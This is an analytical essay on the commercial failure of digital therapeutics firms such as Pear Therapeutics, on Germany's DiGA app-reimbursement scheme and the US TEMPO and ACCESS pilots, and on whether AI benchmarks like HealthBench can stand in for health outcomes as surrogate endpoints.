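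There was little evidence for the more favourable assumption. A one-year study of the same program found identical dropout rates of 38.8% with and without it. The trial's estimate was also imprecise. The model used an odds ratio of 2.3 for staying in treatment (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.60), but the cost per QALY would exceed $150,000 if the odds ratio were 2.0 or less.

The choice of control group mattered too. Tice and colleagues compared the app with medication and counselling alone, because few patients in ordinary care receive vouchers, as the trial's control group had. Using the trial's own control would have cut the cost per QALY to $70,300, because the vouchers add to the control group's costs. Leaving them out was right for an insurer, which needs to know what would change if it paid for the app.

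Ten of the thirteen members of an independent panel voted that the evidence was inadequate to show that reSET-O had a net health benefit, and all thirteen voted the same way on the other two apps. Eight rated reSET-O's long-term value at its price as low, and five rated it as intermediate.

Staying in treatment was a surrogate endpoint, a measure used in place of the outcome that matters. Patient groups told the reviewers that people in recovery want a job, a home and better relationships, but no study of the apps had measured any of these. No randomized trial had tested reSET-O as a phone app either. ICER (2020) noted that patients in the earlier trial had used a computer in a clinic and received a fundamentally different kind of reward.

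Insurers used this assessment. Tai and colleagues reproduce a review in which Healthy Blue, a Medicaid plan in North Carolina, quotes ICER on the lack of trials and adds that few studies tested reSET-O outside a clinic. In a separate policy, the insurer Triple-S classed digital treatments for substance use disorders as investigational, meaning it considered them unproven.

The Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital health products, reached similar conclusions about a wider range of tools. In 2024 it reported that digital tools for managing type 2 diabetes increased spending and brought too little clinical benefit to justify their cost. Its later review of virtual care for opioid addiction found that patients stayed in treatment about 13 days longer over six months, according to pharmaphorum's *PHTI delivers its verdict on DHTs for opioid use disorder*. That is about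 7% of the period. The institute found no evidence that the tools brought more people into care and warned that they might raise costs.

Pear cited its own studies as evidence that its products saved money. MedTech Dive reported one that linked reSET to $3,591 in lower costs per patient. For Somryst, Pear Therapeutics (2022) cited savings of $2,059 per patient, based on comparing the two years after patients started the app with the two years before. Without a control group, Pear could not show how much of that fall was due to the app. Pear also reported that 81% of patients who used reSET "appropriately" were abstinent at twelve weeks. This figure leaves out patients who stopped using it, the ones an insurer would worry about.

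An insurer could reasonably find this unconvincing. A more persuasive study would have randomly assigned clinics to offer the app or not, then compared the total cost of care for all their patients a year later.

### Who agreed to pay

In November 2021, Massachusetts became the first state to cover Pear's addiction apps for all its Medicaid patients, according to MHealthSpot's *Pear Therapeutics ended 2021 with $4.2M in revenue, expects $22M this year* (2022). Prime Therapeutics, a pharmacy benefit manager owned by Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans, signed a contract in 2021 that tied payment to results, and Oklahoma's Medicaid programme later agreed to a similar one. By October 2022, Pear's payers were about ten states, a few Blue Cross plans and the insurer SelectHealth, AIS Health reports.

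Much of this came through what Pear called access agreements rather than ordinary insurance coverage. Under these agreements, a state agency or another organization bought access to the apps for its patients. Government grants helped fund the deals, and Pear hoped that states would also spend money from their settlements with opioid companies. In Tampa, for example, a federal opioid grant paid for reSET-O at a community clinic. South Carolina tried the apps in a women's prison.

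Access agreements got the apps to people whom private insurers might never have paid for, but the income was unreliable. Pear acknowledged in its filing that customers could cut their orders or let an agreement lapse when a grant ended. Cassels told Managed Healthcare Executive that almost half of Pear's revenue came from three payers.

Pear also told investors that insurance covered its products for more than 31.7 million people, or "covered lives," at the end of 2021. Its revenue that year was $4.2 million, or about 13 cents per covered person. Most of those people had neither an addiction nor chronic insomnia, so the count was a poor guide to sales. Pear stopped reporting it in 2022 and began to publish the share of filled prescriptions that payers paid for.

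### Pear's prescriptions, step by step

Pear's revenue from prescriptions depended on four numbers multiplied together: the prescriptions that doctors wrote, the share that patients filled, the share of those that somebody paid for, and the average price. In the third quarter of 2022, doctors wrote a little over 11,400 prescriptions. Patients filled 60% of them, payers paid for 49% of the filled ones, and the average price was $1,345. So

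11,400 × 0.60 × 0.49 × $1,345 ≈ $4.5 million

Pear reported product revenue of only $3.5 million for the quarter. The gap may come from how Pear defined the four measures or when it recorded sales.

The table follows the money through each step. It starts from what Pear would have earned if patients had filled every prescription and payers had paid the $1,665 list price of reSET-O for all of them. (This slightly overstates the potential revenue, because Somryst was cheaper.)

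| Step | Calculation | Revenue left |
|---|---|---|
| Every prescription filled and paid for at list price | 11,400 × $1,665 | $19.0 million |
| After unfilled prescriptions | × 0.60 | $11.4 million |
| After unpaid prescriptions | × 0.49 | $5.6 million |
| After discounts | × ($1,345 / $1,665) | $4.5 million |

Non-payment was a larger problem than unfilled prescriptions. Revenue would have doubled if payers had paid for every filled prescription, but would have risen by only two-thirds if patients had filled every prescription and payers had still paid for 49%. Unfilled prescriptions account for the biggest drop in dollars only because that loss comes before non-payment.

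But Pear's costs that quarter were $30.7 million. Even with every prescription filled and paid for at full price, it would have lost more than $11 million. At the revenue it actually earned per prescription, it needed nearly nine times as many prescriptions to break even, assuming the extra ones cost nothing to supply. In fact, Pear spent $2.6 million supplying products that brought in $3.5 million, a thin margin for a software company.

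The trend was not encouraging either. In the first quarter of 2022, patients filled about 57% of prescriptions and payers paid for about half of those, according to MedTech Dive. Pear Therapeutics (2022) reported rates of 56% and 45% for the second quarter. Pear described its payment rate as increasing when it reached 49% in the autumn, but that was about the same as in the first quarter. Prescriptions grew by about 4% between the second and third quarters.

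Some observers had noticed the problem before Pear went public. MM+M's *With SPAC deal pending, things aren't peachy at Pear* (2021) compared Pear's forecast of 12,500 prescriptions and $4 million in revenue with its price of $1,665 per prescription. At full price, 12,500 prescriptions would have brought in almost $21 million. The trade magazine inferred that Pear was either being paid for very few prescriptions or giving large discounts.

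### Bankruptcy and sale

Pear hoped to raise $400 million when it went public in December 2021, but it raised $175 million. In 2022 it spent $48 million on research and $79.6 million on selling and administration, against revenue of $12.7 million. Its operating loss was $123.4 million. Some of the research money went into new products, although one of its more advanced projects had already failed. In a 112-person trial, an app for schizophrenia that Pear had developed with the drug company Novartis did no better than a placebo app on any measure.

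Pear cut staff in July and November 2022 but still forecast revenue of $27 million to $37 million for 2023. In January it set out to raise up to $150 million by selling shares, but had raised only $980,000 by the end of March. BioWorld's *Pear Therapeutics Inc* reports that Pear withdrew its forecasts on 17 March. On 7 April it filed for bankruptcy and laid off 170 people, leaving 15. It also stopped accepting prescriptions and refills, according to mHealthIntelligence's *Digital Therapeutics Provider Files for Bankruptcy, Cuts 92% of Workforce*. Nobody else made reSET, so its patients couldn't switch to another manufacturer's version, as patients taking a drug often can.

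Pear's assets sold for about $6 million in May 2023, far less than the $30 million it owed a lender. Nox Health, a sleep care company, bought Somryst for $3.9 million, and Harvest Bio bought reSET and reSET-O for about $2 million. The two addiction apps then passed to PursueCare, which treats addiction by telehealth. They may do better there, because a clinic can use an app as part of care that insurers already pay for.

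### Akili, Better Therapeutics and Woebot

Akili had even less success with insurers than Pear. AIS Health reported that 1,719 clinicians wrote 4,558 prescriptions for EndeavorRx in 2022, including refills. Insurers paid for 3% of these, or about 137 prescriptions. Families paid for 94% themselves, and Akili gave away the other 3%. Product revenue for the year was $323,000, or about $71 per prescription.

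The non-prescription version that Akili launched for adults in June 2023 was free to download, with in-app purchases of about $25 to $130. In September 2023 Akili abandoned its prescription business and laid off about 40% of its staff. Virtual Therapeutics, a private company that makes mental health games, bought Akili in July 2024 for about $34 million and continued to sell the adult version. The merger that took Akili public two years earlier had valued it at around $1 billion.

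Better Therapeutics ran out of money before insurers had much chance to decide whether to cover its product, AspyreRx. The company laid off 35% of its staff in early 2023 while waiting for FDA authorization, which came that July. It dismissed its remaining employees about eight months later, in March 2024. Click Therapeutics bought its assets, but AspyreRx went off the market.

Woebot was a chatbot that offered cognitive behavioural therapy techniques without a prescription. Staff wrote its replies in advance instead of having a language model generate them. About 1.5 million people had used it by the time Woebot Health shut the app down on 30 June 2025. The founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the main reason for the shutdown was the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for authorization. She also said that AI was moving faster than regulators, and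 that the FDA had not worked out how to handle products built on large language models.

Darcy's explanation is plausible, though a founder has an obvious reason to blame the regulator. Woebot was also losing its novelty. By 2025 anyone could talk about their problems to a general AI assistant, often for free. These assistants gave more flexible replies than Woebot, and their developers needed no authorization.

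### Which explanation fits

Pear's chief executive, Corey McCann, blamed insurers, who he said could refuse to pay for treatments that were effective and saved money. Payment rules did a lot of damage to Pear, but they cannot be the whole explanation. If they were the main problem, companies that did not depend on insurers' drug budgets should have done much better. Akili did not, after it switched to selling directly to the public. DarioHealth, which sold its diabetes and other programs to employers and health plans without prescriptions, had revenue of $27.7 million in 2022, more than twice Pear's, and still lost $63.8 million. The Medicare codes should provide a better test. If McCann was right, sales of the mental health apps that qualify should grow much faster than sales of apps for other conditions.

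Weak evidence explains some of the refusals. Insurers cited the lack of long-term results for reSET-O, and they paid for almost none of the prescriptions for EndeavorRx, whose authorized claim was about performance on a computer test. But payers did not consistently reward better evidence. Somryst had the strongest trials of Pear's three products and the least success with insurers, according to Tai and colleagues. States bought the addiction apps instead, even after ICER's panel voted against reSET-O. They probably did so because they were under pressure to reduce opioid deaths and had money set aside for it.

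Commercial success or failure is poor evidence of whether a product works. AspyreRx lowered blood sugar in a trial of 669 people, and its maker closed anyway. Developers of AI assistants can point to hundreds of millions of users, but those numbers are poor evidence that the assistants work.

Prescribers' habits were also an obstacle. In a survey that AIS Health cites, 22% of health care providers had prescribed a digital therapeutic, although 87% were interested in doing so. The clinicians who prescribed EndeavorRx in 2022 wrote an average of fewer than three prescriptions each. Pear Therapeutics did better with a small group of enthusiasts. In a 2021 investor presentation, it reported more than 20,000 prescriptions since launch and just over 700 clinicians who had prescribed its addiction apps. This problem is hard to separate from payment, because a doctor has little reason to learn to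 use a product that the patient's insurer will probably refuse to cover. It also doesn't explain what happened to Woebot or DarioHealth, which did not need prescriptions.

Market conditions explain when the companies failed better than why. Pear, Akili and Better Therapeutics all went public in 2021 or 2022 by merging with listed shell companies, just before rising interest rates made investors less patient with companies that lost money. Many unrelated businesses had the same trouble. Managed Healthcare Executive cites a Wall Street Journal count of at least a dozen bankruptcies among companies that had merged with such shells, with more than 100 others running out of cash. Andy Molnar, who led the Digital Therapeutics Alliance, thought Pear might have survived with another year to operate. That seems optimistic, since Pear would have needed to raise about $100 million more to get through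 a year like 2022.

Cost is the explanation that fits the most cases. Each company paid for trials, regulatory work and a sales force, as a drug company does, but buyers compared its product with cheap apps. A drug company can recover these costs because a successful drug brings in hundreds of millions of dollars a year and patents keep competitors away. Pear could not have covered its costs in late 2022 even if every payer had agreed to pay for its products. The companies might have lasted longer if they had launched one product in a few clinics and expanded only once payers were renewing their contracts.

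Developers of AI assistants can spread the cost of a trial over far more users than the digital therapeutics companies could. The 669-person trial that was a major expense for Better Therapeutics would be a small one for a leading AI company. A hospital or employer deciding whether to pay for an assistant can therefore reasonably ask for what ICER wanted from Pear: a comparison with what people already use, results that last beyond the first few weeks, and the total cost after any savings.

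## Access first and proof later: Germany's app scheme and the American pilots

Insurers wanted longer studies before they would pay companies like Pear, but the companies needed the insurers' money to run those studies. Provisional access is one solution. A regulator lets a company sell a product, or a payer pays for it, before anyone has shown that it works. In return, the company must collect data, and it should lose access if the data don't show that the product works. Germany has done this nationwide for apps since 2020, and the United States started two linked programmes in 2026.

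### How an app gets onto the German list

Germans call these apps DiGA, short for *digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (digital health applications). About 73 million people with statutory health insurance are entitled to them under a 2019 law, according to BfArM, the federal regulator of drugs and medical devices. The insurers' national association, GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), sets out the route in its latest annual report:

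1. The company applies to BfArM, which has three months to check the app's data protection, technical quality, ease of use and evidence. The app must either improve patients' health or improve their care in some way that matters to them.
2. If a lower-risk app looks promising but lacks proof, BfArM can list it provisionally for 12 months, or 24 at most. A higher-risk app needs proof from the start.
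3. For the first year the company sets its own price. Insurers must pay it whenever a doctor or psychotherapist prescribes the app. Patients with the right diagnosis can also ask their insurer for the app directly.
4. Meanwhile, the company runs a study comparing patients who have the app with patients who don't. The comparison group may receive ordinary treatment or none. Most companies have chosen a randomized trial.
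5. BfArM then lists the app permanently or removes it.
6. A negotiated price applies from the thirteenth month. If the two sides agree on it later than that, the company has to pay back the difference. A company whose app fails must normally repay everything it received after the first year, but it keeps the first year's money.

Many applicants do not get even a provisional listing. Slides by the regulator's president, Broich (2025), sort 138 unsuccessful applications by their faults. The analysis of early data was inadequate in 47, and the study or its design was inadequate in 38. Some companies had tested their app on five or nine people, and some had tested a different product.

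### What became of the first 74 apps

| Status at the end of 2025 | Apps |
|---|---|
| Permanent from the start | 14 |
| Provisional, then permanent | 34 |
| Provisional, then removed | 16 |
| Still provisional | 10 |

That left 58 apps on the list. The consultancy MTRC counted 61 on 23 February 2026.

Fifty apps had finished their provisional period, and 16 (32%) had failed to show a benefit. About one in five of the 34 that succeeded ended up with a narrower use than they started with. The manufacturers' association, SVDGV (2025), had earlier reported that more than two thirds of provisional apps had become permanent, and cited this as confirmation that the scheme works.

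The failures are at least as informative. BfArM had already looked at early data on these apps and judged them promising. Had it stopped there, most or all of the 16 would probably still be on sale. (Removal does not prove that an app is useless, since a company can also run out of money or recruit too few patients for its study.)

Germany also got apps to patients much better than Pear did. Patients redeemed 695,000 activation codes in 2025, 63% more than the year before, and about 1.6 million since the scheme began. They redeemed 82% of the codes that insurers issued, whereas Pear's patients filled about 60% of their prescriptions. Insurers spent €171 million on the apps in 2025 and €401 million in total. But one obesity app, Oviva Direkt, accounted for 44% of the codes redeemed in 2025.

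Despite this, nine manufacturers had filed for insolvency by the end of 2025. German insurers had no right to refuse payment, so these insolvencies are some evidence against the view that American companies failed mainly because insurers refused to pay. The repayments the manufacturers owed may have contributed, however.

### The cost of free pricing

Companies have set first-year prices between €119 and €2,077, usually for 90 days of use. By the end of 2025, 40 apps had a price set by negotiation or by an arbitration board. Their average price fell 59%, from €552 to €227.

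Price caps do little to restrain first-year prices, because the caps are calculated from the companies' own prices. The cap for mental health apps from April 2026 is €599, more than twice the average negotiated price. Apps whose main function relies on AI are exempt from the caps.

Provisional listing has also lasted longer than planned, 20 months on average instead of 12. GKV-Spitzenverband calculates that insurers spent €88 million on apps in their first year on the list, €56 million more than they would have spent at the average negotiated price. Insurers cannot recover that excess, but companies are supposed to return the €63 million that insurers overpaid in the second year.

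Some companies won't be able to repay insurers. BfArM listed sinCephalea, an app to prevent migraine, in October 2022 and removed it 24 months later because it saw no proof of benefit. The company went to court, and a judge ordered BfArM to put the app back on the provisional list while the case continued. Insurers kept paying €690 per prescription. Insolvency proceedings against the company began in February 2025, and the app came off the list on 22 January 2026, after a higher court had ruled. Insurers may be owed more than €10 million for this app, and GKV-Spitzenverband does not expect them to recover it.

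Germany withdraws products that fail, including seven in 2025, the most in any year so far. But a withdrawal can take more than three years, and a company with little left to lose has good reason to use every appeal.

### What the insurers want, and the manufacturers' reply

The insurers want negotiated prices to apply from the first day and want to abolish provisional listing. Their own figures support the first demand better than the second. They paid only about €7.5 million for the 16 failed apps in the first year, less than 2% of all spending. They may also fail to recover more than €25 million in repayments on removed apps. Together these sums are about 8% of spending, and a lower starting price would have reduced them. High prices for apps that stayed on the list cost considerably more.

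The insurers also object to how companies find patients. On some telemedicine sites, a patient fills in a short questionnaire and then has a video call with an unfamiliar doctor, who certifies the diagnosis. Some companies advertise "clinically confirmed" effects for apps that are still on the provisional list. Prescriptions do not state a diagnosis, so insurers cannot easily check whether an app went to the patients it was meant for.

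Manufacturers see the same report differently. BVMed, a medical technology association, complained that the report concentrates on cost and ignores what the apps contribute to complex care, according to E-HEALTH-COM (2026). Oviva, which makes the obesity app, presents its growth as a sign of unmet need in *Neuer GKV-Bericht* (2026). DeutschesApothekenPortal's *Vier Jahre DiGA-Rahmenvereinbarung* (2026), a press release on pricing, argues that growing demands for evidence are slowing innovation.

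BVMed has a point. The insurers' report covers prescriptions and spending but not health gained, so it cannot show whether €227 is a good price. Oviva's argument is weaker, because sales would also rise if the company advertised more.

Since January 2026, price agreements have also had to tie part of the payment to results. Under a draft regulation from 2025, companies would report how long and how often patients use each app, how satisfied they are and how they rate their own health. The first reports would not reach BfArM until April 2027. Insurers and manufacturers both call the plan bureaucratic and expect to learn nothing from it. The reports would probably add little evidence of benefit, because they would have no comparison group. The rules may change again under a draft law that GKV-Spitzenverband commented on in May 2026.

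### TEMPO: selling before authorization

The American version divides market access and payment between two agencies. The FDA's pilot, TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), lets companies offer a device before the agency has authorized it. Medicare's ACCESS model (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions) pays for care that uses such devices.

The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions* limits entry to manufacturers based in the United States. Their device must support outpatient treatment under a clinician's supervision, pose no serious risk, and be for a condition that ACCESS covers, such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic muscle or joint pain, depression or anxiety. The FDA expects to choose about ten manufacturers in each of four areas, so the law firm Manatt's analysis, *Access Unlocked Part 2*, puts the maximum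 at 40.

The FDA can agree not to enforce the authorization requirement for these companies. It may also waive its rules on experimental devices, including those on informed consent and review by an ethics board. Patients must still be told that the device is part of the pilot and must consent, according to Manatt.

In return, the FDA looks for four main things from a company:

- data showing that the device is adequately safe and a reasonable case that it could help
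- a plan for collecting data on how it performs in ordinary use
- performance goals for patients' outcomes, with a statistical plan for judging them
- interim reports, for example every six months, on harms, new risks and progress

The FDA expects each company to apply for ordinary authorization eventually, using data from the pilot. It agrees on a timetable with each company instead of setting a common deadline like Germany's 24 months. A company loses its protection if it offers the device outside ACCESS for the same purpose. Morgan Lewis (2025), another law firm, thought the FDA had given little concrete detail about what companies would gain by joining.

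Dexcom became the first participant on 22 July 2026, with a programme that gives people guidance based on their glucose readings. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether devices in the pilot are effective. By 21 August, the remote-monitoring company Cadence and two mental health companies, Limbic and SonderMind, had brought the number of participants to four. SonderMind's product is a phone app for adults with moderate depression or anxiety to use alongside therapy or medication, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*.

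### ACCESS: payment for results

ACCESS began on 5 July 2026 and will run for ten years. Any organization that can bill Medicare for clinicians' services may apply if it appoints a physician to oversee care (CMS, *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications*). More than 150 had applied by April (Medical Economics, 2026). In September CMS extended the model to more chronic conditions (Landi, 2026, *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions*).

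Organizations receive a fixed amount per patient per year, whatever mixture of clinicians and software they use. These are the maximum amounts until the end of 2027, from CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*:

| Conditions | First year | Follow-on year |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure, prediabetes and similar risks | $360 | $180 |
| Diabetes, kidney disease or heart disease | $420 | $210 |
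| Chronic muscle or joint pain | $180 | None |
| Depression or anxiety | $180 | $90 |

Medicare pays 80% of this and the patient owes 20%, though organizations may waive the patient's share. For a first-year patient with depression, Medicare's share is $144. It pays half of that in monthly installments of $12 and withholds the other $72 until the year ends.

To be sure of receiving the withheld half, an organization must get at least 50% of its patients to their targets. A patient counts as a success only if they complete the year and meet every required target. For depression and anxiety, the organization must report scores on standard symptom questionnaires, and those scores must reach a set level or improve by a set amount. It must also submit a questionnaire on daily functioning. If it doesn't send the first measurements within 60 days, CMS removes the patient from the model. To keep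 billing, the organization must continue treating patients and report quarterly.

CMS handles dropouts well by counting patients who quit or stop responding as failures. An organization therefore cannot improve its results by counting only patients who stayed, as Pear did for reSET.

The rule on timing is less strict. For depression and anxiety, an organization may submit its final scores up to 180 days before the end of the year, and a success still counts if the patient later gets worse. Symptoms of depression come and go, so an organization that measures often has a fair chance of recording a score while the patient is temporarily better.

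### Unpacked: AI therapy by telephone

Limbic's Unpacked is the most direct test so far of provisional access for an AI therapist. An AI voice agent calls patients for scheduled 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. Limbic said in an announcement on City AM that licensed clinicians supervise each patient's care throughout. MedTech Dive describes the company as London-based, so it presumably takes part through an American business.

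Unpacked is only for Medicare patients in ACCESS who have clinically significant depression or anxiety. That excludes people with mild symptoms, most people under 65 and anyone in a private Medicare Advantage plan. CMS also sets medical exclusions for each group of conditions in ACCESS.

Limbic must give the FDA information on outcomes, safety and how patients use the service, and give CMS the symptom and functioning scores it needs for payment. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) notes that the public record does not show what evidence the FDA reviewed before it admitted Unpacked. Limbic has, however, published a randomized study of its AI.

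The payment may limit how closely clinicians can supervise. If a clinician's time costs $100 an hour, $180 buys less than two hours per patient per year, with nothing left for the software. In the Therabot trial, staff read every reply the chatbot sent. A company could hardly do that at this price, so its clinicians will probably have to rely on summaries and alerts.

### Can the data show that a product works?

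Neither American programme requires a control group, and this is their main weakness. Suppose one organization offers an app that does nothing, but 52% of its patients recover on their own. That organization earns full payment. Another treats people with long-standing depression, only 30% of whom would have reached the target without help. Its app raises that to 45%, which is a large benefit, but CMS may still cut its payment.

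Physical measurements have the same problem. In CMS's example, a patient who starts with a systolic blood pressure of 160 meets the target by reaching 145. People are more likely to enter a programme after an unusually high reading, so some will be closer to 145 at the next reading even without treatment.

The FDA's performance goals do not solve this problem, because we cannot tell from a fixed goal how many patients would have reached it without the device. If a third of the apps that looked promising to BfArM in Germany could not show a benefit in a proper comparison, some of those in TEMPO probably won't either, and their uncontrolled data may not reveal this.

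Data without a control group can still show that patients quit after the first call, or that the AI mishandles a mention of suicide.

Organizations in ACCESS could add a control group without much difficulty, since they already have to collect symptom scores. When more patients sign up than an organization can take at once, it could randomly choose who starts now and who starts in three months, then compare the two groups' symptoms just before the second group begins. About 356 patients with complete results would be enough to detect an effect of 0.3. The comparison would have the usual faults of a waiting-list control, but it would be far better than having no control group.

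It is too early to know whether the FDA will remove products that disappoint. The pilot leaves the law unchanged, so the agency can start enforcing its requirements again. But the precedent is not very encouraging, because the agency's emergency policy for psychiatric apps, which began in April 2020, lasted three and a half years.

### Who carries the risk in the meantime

In Germany, insurers carry most of the financial risk, and their members pay for it through contributions. In ACCESS, Medicare risks at most $72 on a first-year patient with depression before it sees any results, and the organization treating the patient risks the rest. This is much better for taxpayers, but the full-year payment of $180, which also has to cover clinicians, is less than German insurers typically pay for 90 days of an app alone. That leaves a small company little money for a good trial.

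The risk to patients under both systems is that someone who spends six months on a treatment that doesn't work may put off finding one that does. Patients in ACCESS remain free to use any other Medicare service, but CMS can reduce an organization's payment if too many of its patients start similar treatment elsewhere. For depression, a first psychiatric evaluation by another provider counts towards this limit. CMS reasonably wants to avoid paying twice for the same care, but the rule gives the organization a reason not to refer a patient who isn't improving.

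Germany gets better evidence for its money, while ACCESS puts less money at risk. A payer could combine the two by paying a modest price from the first day and requiring a comparative study by a fixed date. Fewer small companies could then afford to take part, because they could no longer use a high first-year price to pay for the study. A payer that wanted to include them could fund the studies directly, which would probably cost less than overpaying for every prescription.

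## When a benchmark can stand in for an outcome

Benchmarks are a quicker alternative to long comparative studies, much as surrogate endpoints are in medicine. Trials often measure blood pressure instead of strokes, and tumour shrinkage instead of survival. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 20% to 78% of trials use a surrogate as their primary outcome, depending on the disease and the definition.

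A developer who cites a benchmark score as evidence that an assistant helps people is also using a surrogate. Statisticians have worked out how to test surrogates, partly because some surrogates failed badly.

### The CAST heart trial

By the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had many extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. Drugs could suppress the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them believing this would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that belief. Its patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*. The researchers first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, which were the surrogate for survival, and only then randomly assigned the patient to the drug or a placebo.

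The researchers stopped testing two drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported. That is one extra death for about every 21 people treated. Irregular heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to control, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

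Extra beats did predict death. But a badly damaged heart probably produces more extra beats and is also more likely to fail, so extra beats and death can go together even if the beats cause few of the deaths. Suppressing the beats does not repair the damage. The drugs also harmed the heart in a way the researchers could not explain when they published the final results. The correlation came from comparing sicker patients with healthier ones, so it could not show what would happen if doctors changed the number of beats.

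Benchmarks could mislead in the same way. Models with higher scores may have been more useful so far because better training improved both their scores and their usefulness. If a developer instead raises the score by training the model on similar questions, the model may not become more useful. Akili's attention test raised the same doubt, because the game gave children practice at something close to the test.

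CAST does not show that all surrogates fail. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors overextended even CAST's own result by applying it to patients with kinds of heart disease that the trial had not included.

### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test of a surrogate in 1989, according to Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*. Let Z be the treatment a patient receives, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. P(T | Z) means the probability of each outcome given the treatment. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events*, a paper on a possible surrogate for heart disease, lists four conditions, which in symbols are:

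1. The treatment affects the outcome: P(T | Z) ≠ P(T).
2. The treatment affects the surrogate: P(S | Z) ≠ P(S).
3. The surrogate predicts the outcome: P(T | S) ≠ P(T).
4. For patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome: P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet because the surrogate must account for the treatment's whole effect. Extra heartbeats did not meet this condition in CAST. If they had accounted for everything the drugs did, deaths should have been less common among the patients taking them.

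For a benchmark, the fourth condition means that two assistants with the same score must lead to the same outcomes, whatever their other differences. This is hard to believe, because one might give its advice in three clear sentences and the other in two pages that most people don't finish.

The criteria also have technical problems. A trial that finds no remaining effect of treatment may have been too small to detect one. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that data can also satisfy the fourth condition without any causal link between the effects on the surrogate and the outcome, because something else may influence both. This can lead to the "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome worse.

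### The test across many trials

A more practical method uses many trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. For each trial, researchers record the treatment's effect on the surrogate, x, and its effect on the outcome, y. They then fit a line through the results:

y = a + bx

The slope, b, is the expected change in the effect on the outcome for each additional unit of effect on the surrogate. The intercept, a, is the expected effect on the outcome of a treatment that does not change the surrogate. When a new trial has measured only the surrogate, researchers can put its result into the equation to predict the effect on the outcome, as *Uncertainty in the Bayesian meta-analysis of normally distributed surrogate endpoints* describes.

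Weir and Taylor distinguish two measures of how good a surrogate is. The individual-level R² describes how closely the surrogate and the outcome are associated among patients. The trial-level R² describes how much of the variation between trials in a treatment's effect on the outcome can be explained by its effect on the surrogate. Extra heartbeats were associated with death among patients, but doctors needed to know whether a treatment's effect on extra heartbeats predicted its effect on deaths.

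It is not obvious how high the trial-level R² should be. The German institute IQWiG, which assesses treatments, uses the correlation, r, between the two effects. It accepts a surrogate if the lower confidence limit of r is above 0.85 and rejects it if the upper limit is below 0.7, according to *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis*, a study of breast cancer trials. For cases in between, it proposes using the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a benefit in the true outcome with 95% confidence.

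The following example is invented. Suppose researchers have run many trials of health assistants, and the fitted line has an intercept of zero and a slope of 0.02 standard deviations of health outcome per benchmark point. Suppose also that the standard error of a prediction for a new assistant is 0.1. The 95% prediction interval for a gain of x points is then

0.02x ± 1.96 × 0.1

The lower end is above zero only if x is greater than 0.196 / 0.02 = 9.8, so the surrogate threshold effect is about 10 points.

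| Gain in benchmark score | Predicted effect on health (d) | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 0.08 | −0.12 to 0.28 |
| 10 points | 0.20 | 0.00 to 0.40 |
| 15 points | 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 |

On these numbers, an assistant that gained 4 points would probably help people a little more than the old one, but it could easily do worse. If the slope were only 0.01, the threshold would double to about 20 points. Running more trials would make the line more precise, but some error would remain because products with the same gain in score can have different effects. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* explains that this is true of surrogates generally, and that no amount of data will eliminate the error unless the trial-level R² is exactly 1.

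### How HealthBench works

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to measure how well language models answer health questions. The model being tested writes the next reply in each of 5,000 conversations. OpenAI generated some of the conversations with software and took others from people trying to make models fail, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The conversations cover several languages, and the supposed users include patients and clinicians.

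The criteria for judging the replies were written by 262 physicians. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese benchmark, puts the total at 48,562, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Another language model, GPT-4.1, checks whether the reply meets each one, and the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum.

In another invented example, a user describes crushing chest pain, and the physicians have written three criteria: +10 for telling the user to call an ambulance, +5 for telling them not to drive, and −8 for suggesting an antacid first. The maximum score is 15. A reply that mentions only the ambulance scores 10/15, or 67%. If it also suggests an antacid first, it scores 2/15, or 13%.

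Physicians often disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion, which limits how precise the grading can be. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), an adaptation for Japan, compared automatic graders with physicians on 52 of the original conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the graders scored about 0.67 against the physicians, only slightly below the 0.73 that the physicians scored against each other.

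HealthBench Professional, the latest version of OpenAI's benchmark, covers questions from clinicians. About a third of its examples come from physicians looking for weaknesses in the models, and OpenAI included the hardest conversations at 3.5 times their natural rate, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* in Becker's Physician Leadership. When OpenAI launched the benchmark in April 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. Nobody treated patients in this comparison, so the scores don't show that patients would do better with the assistant.

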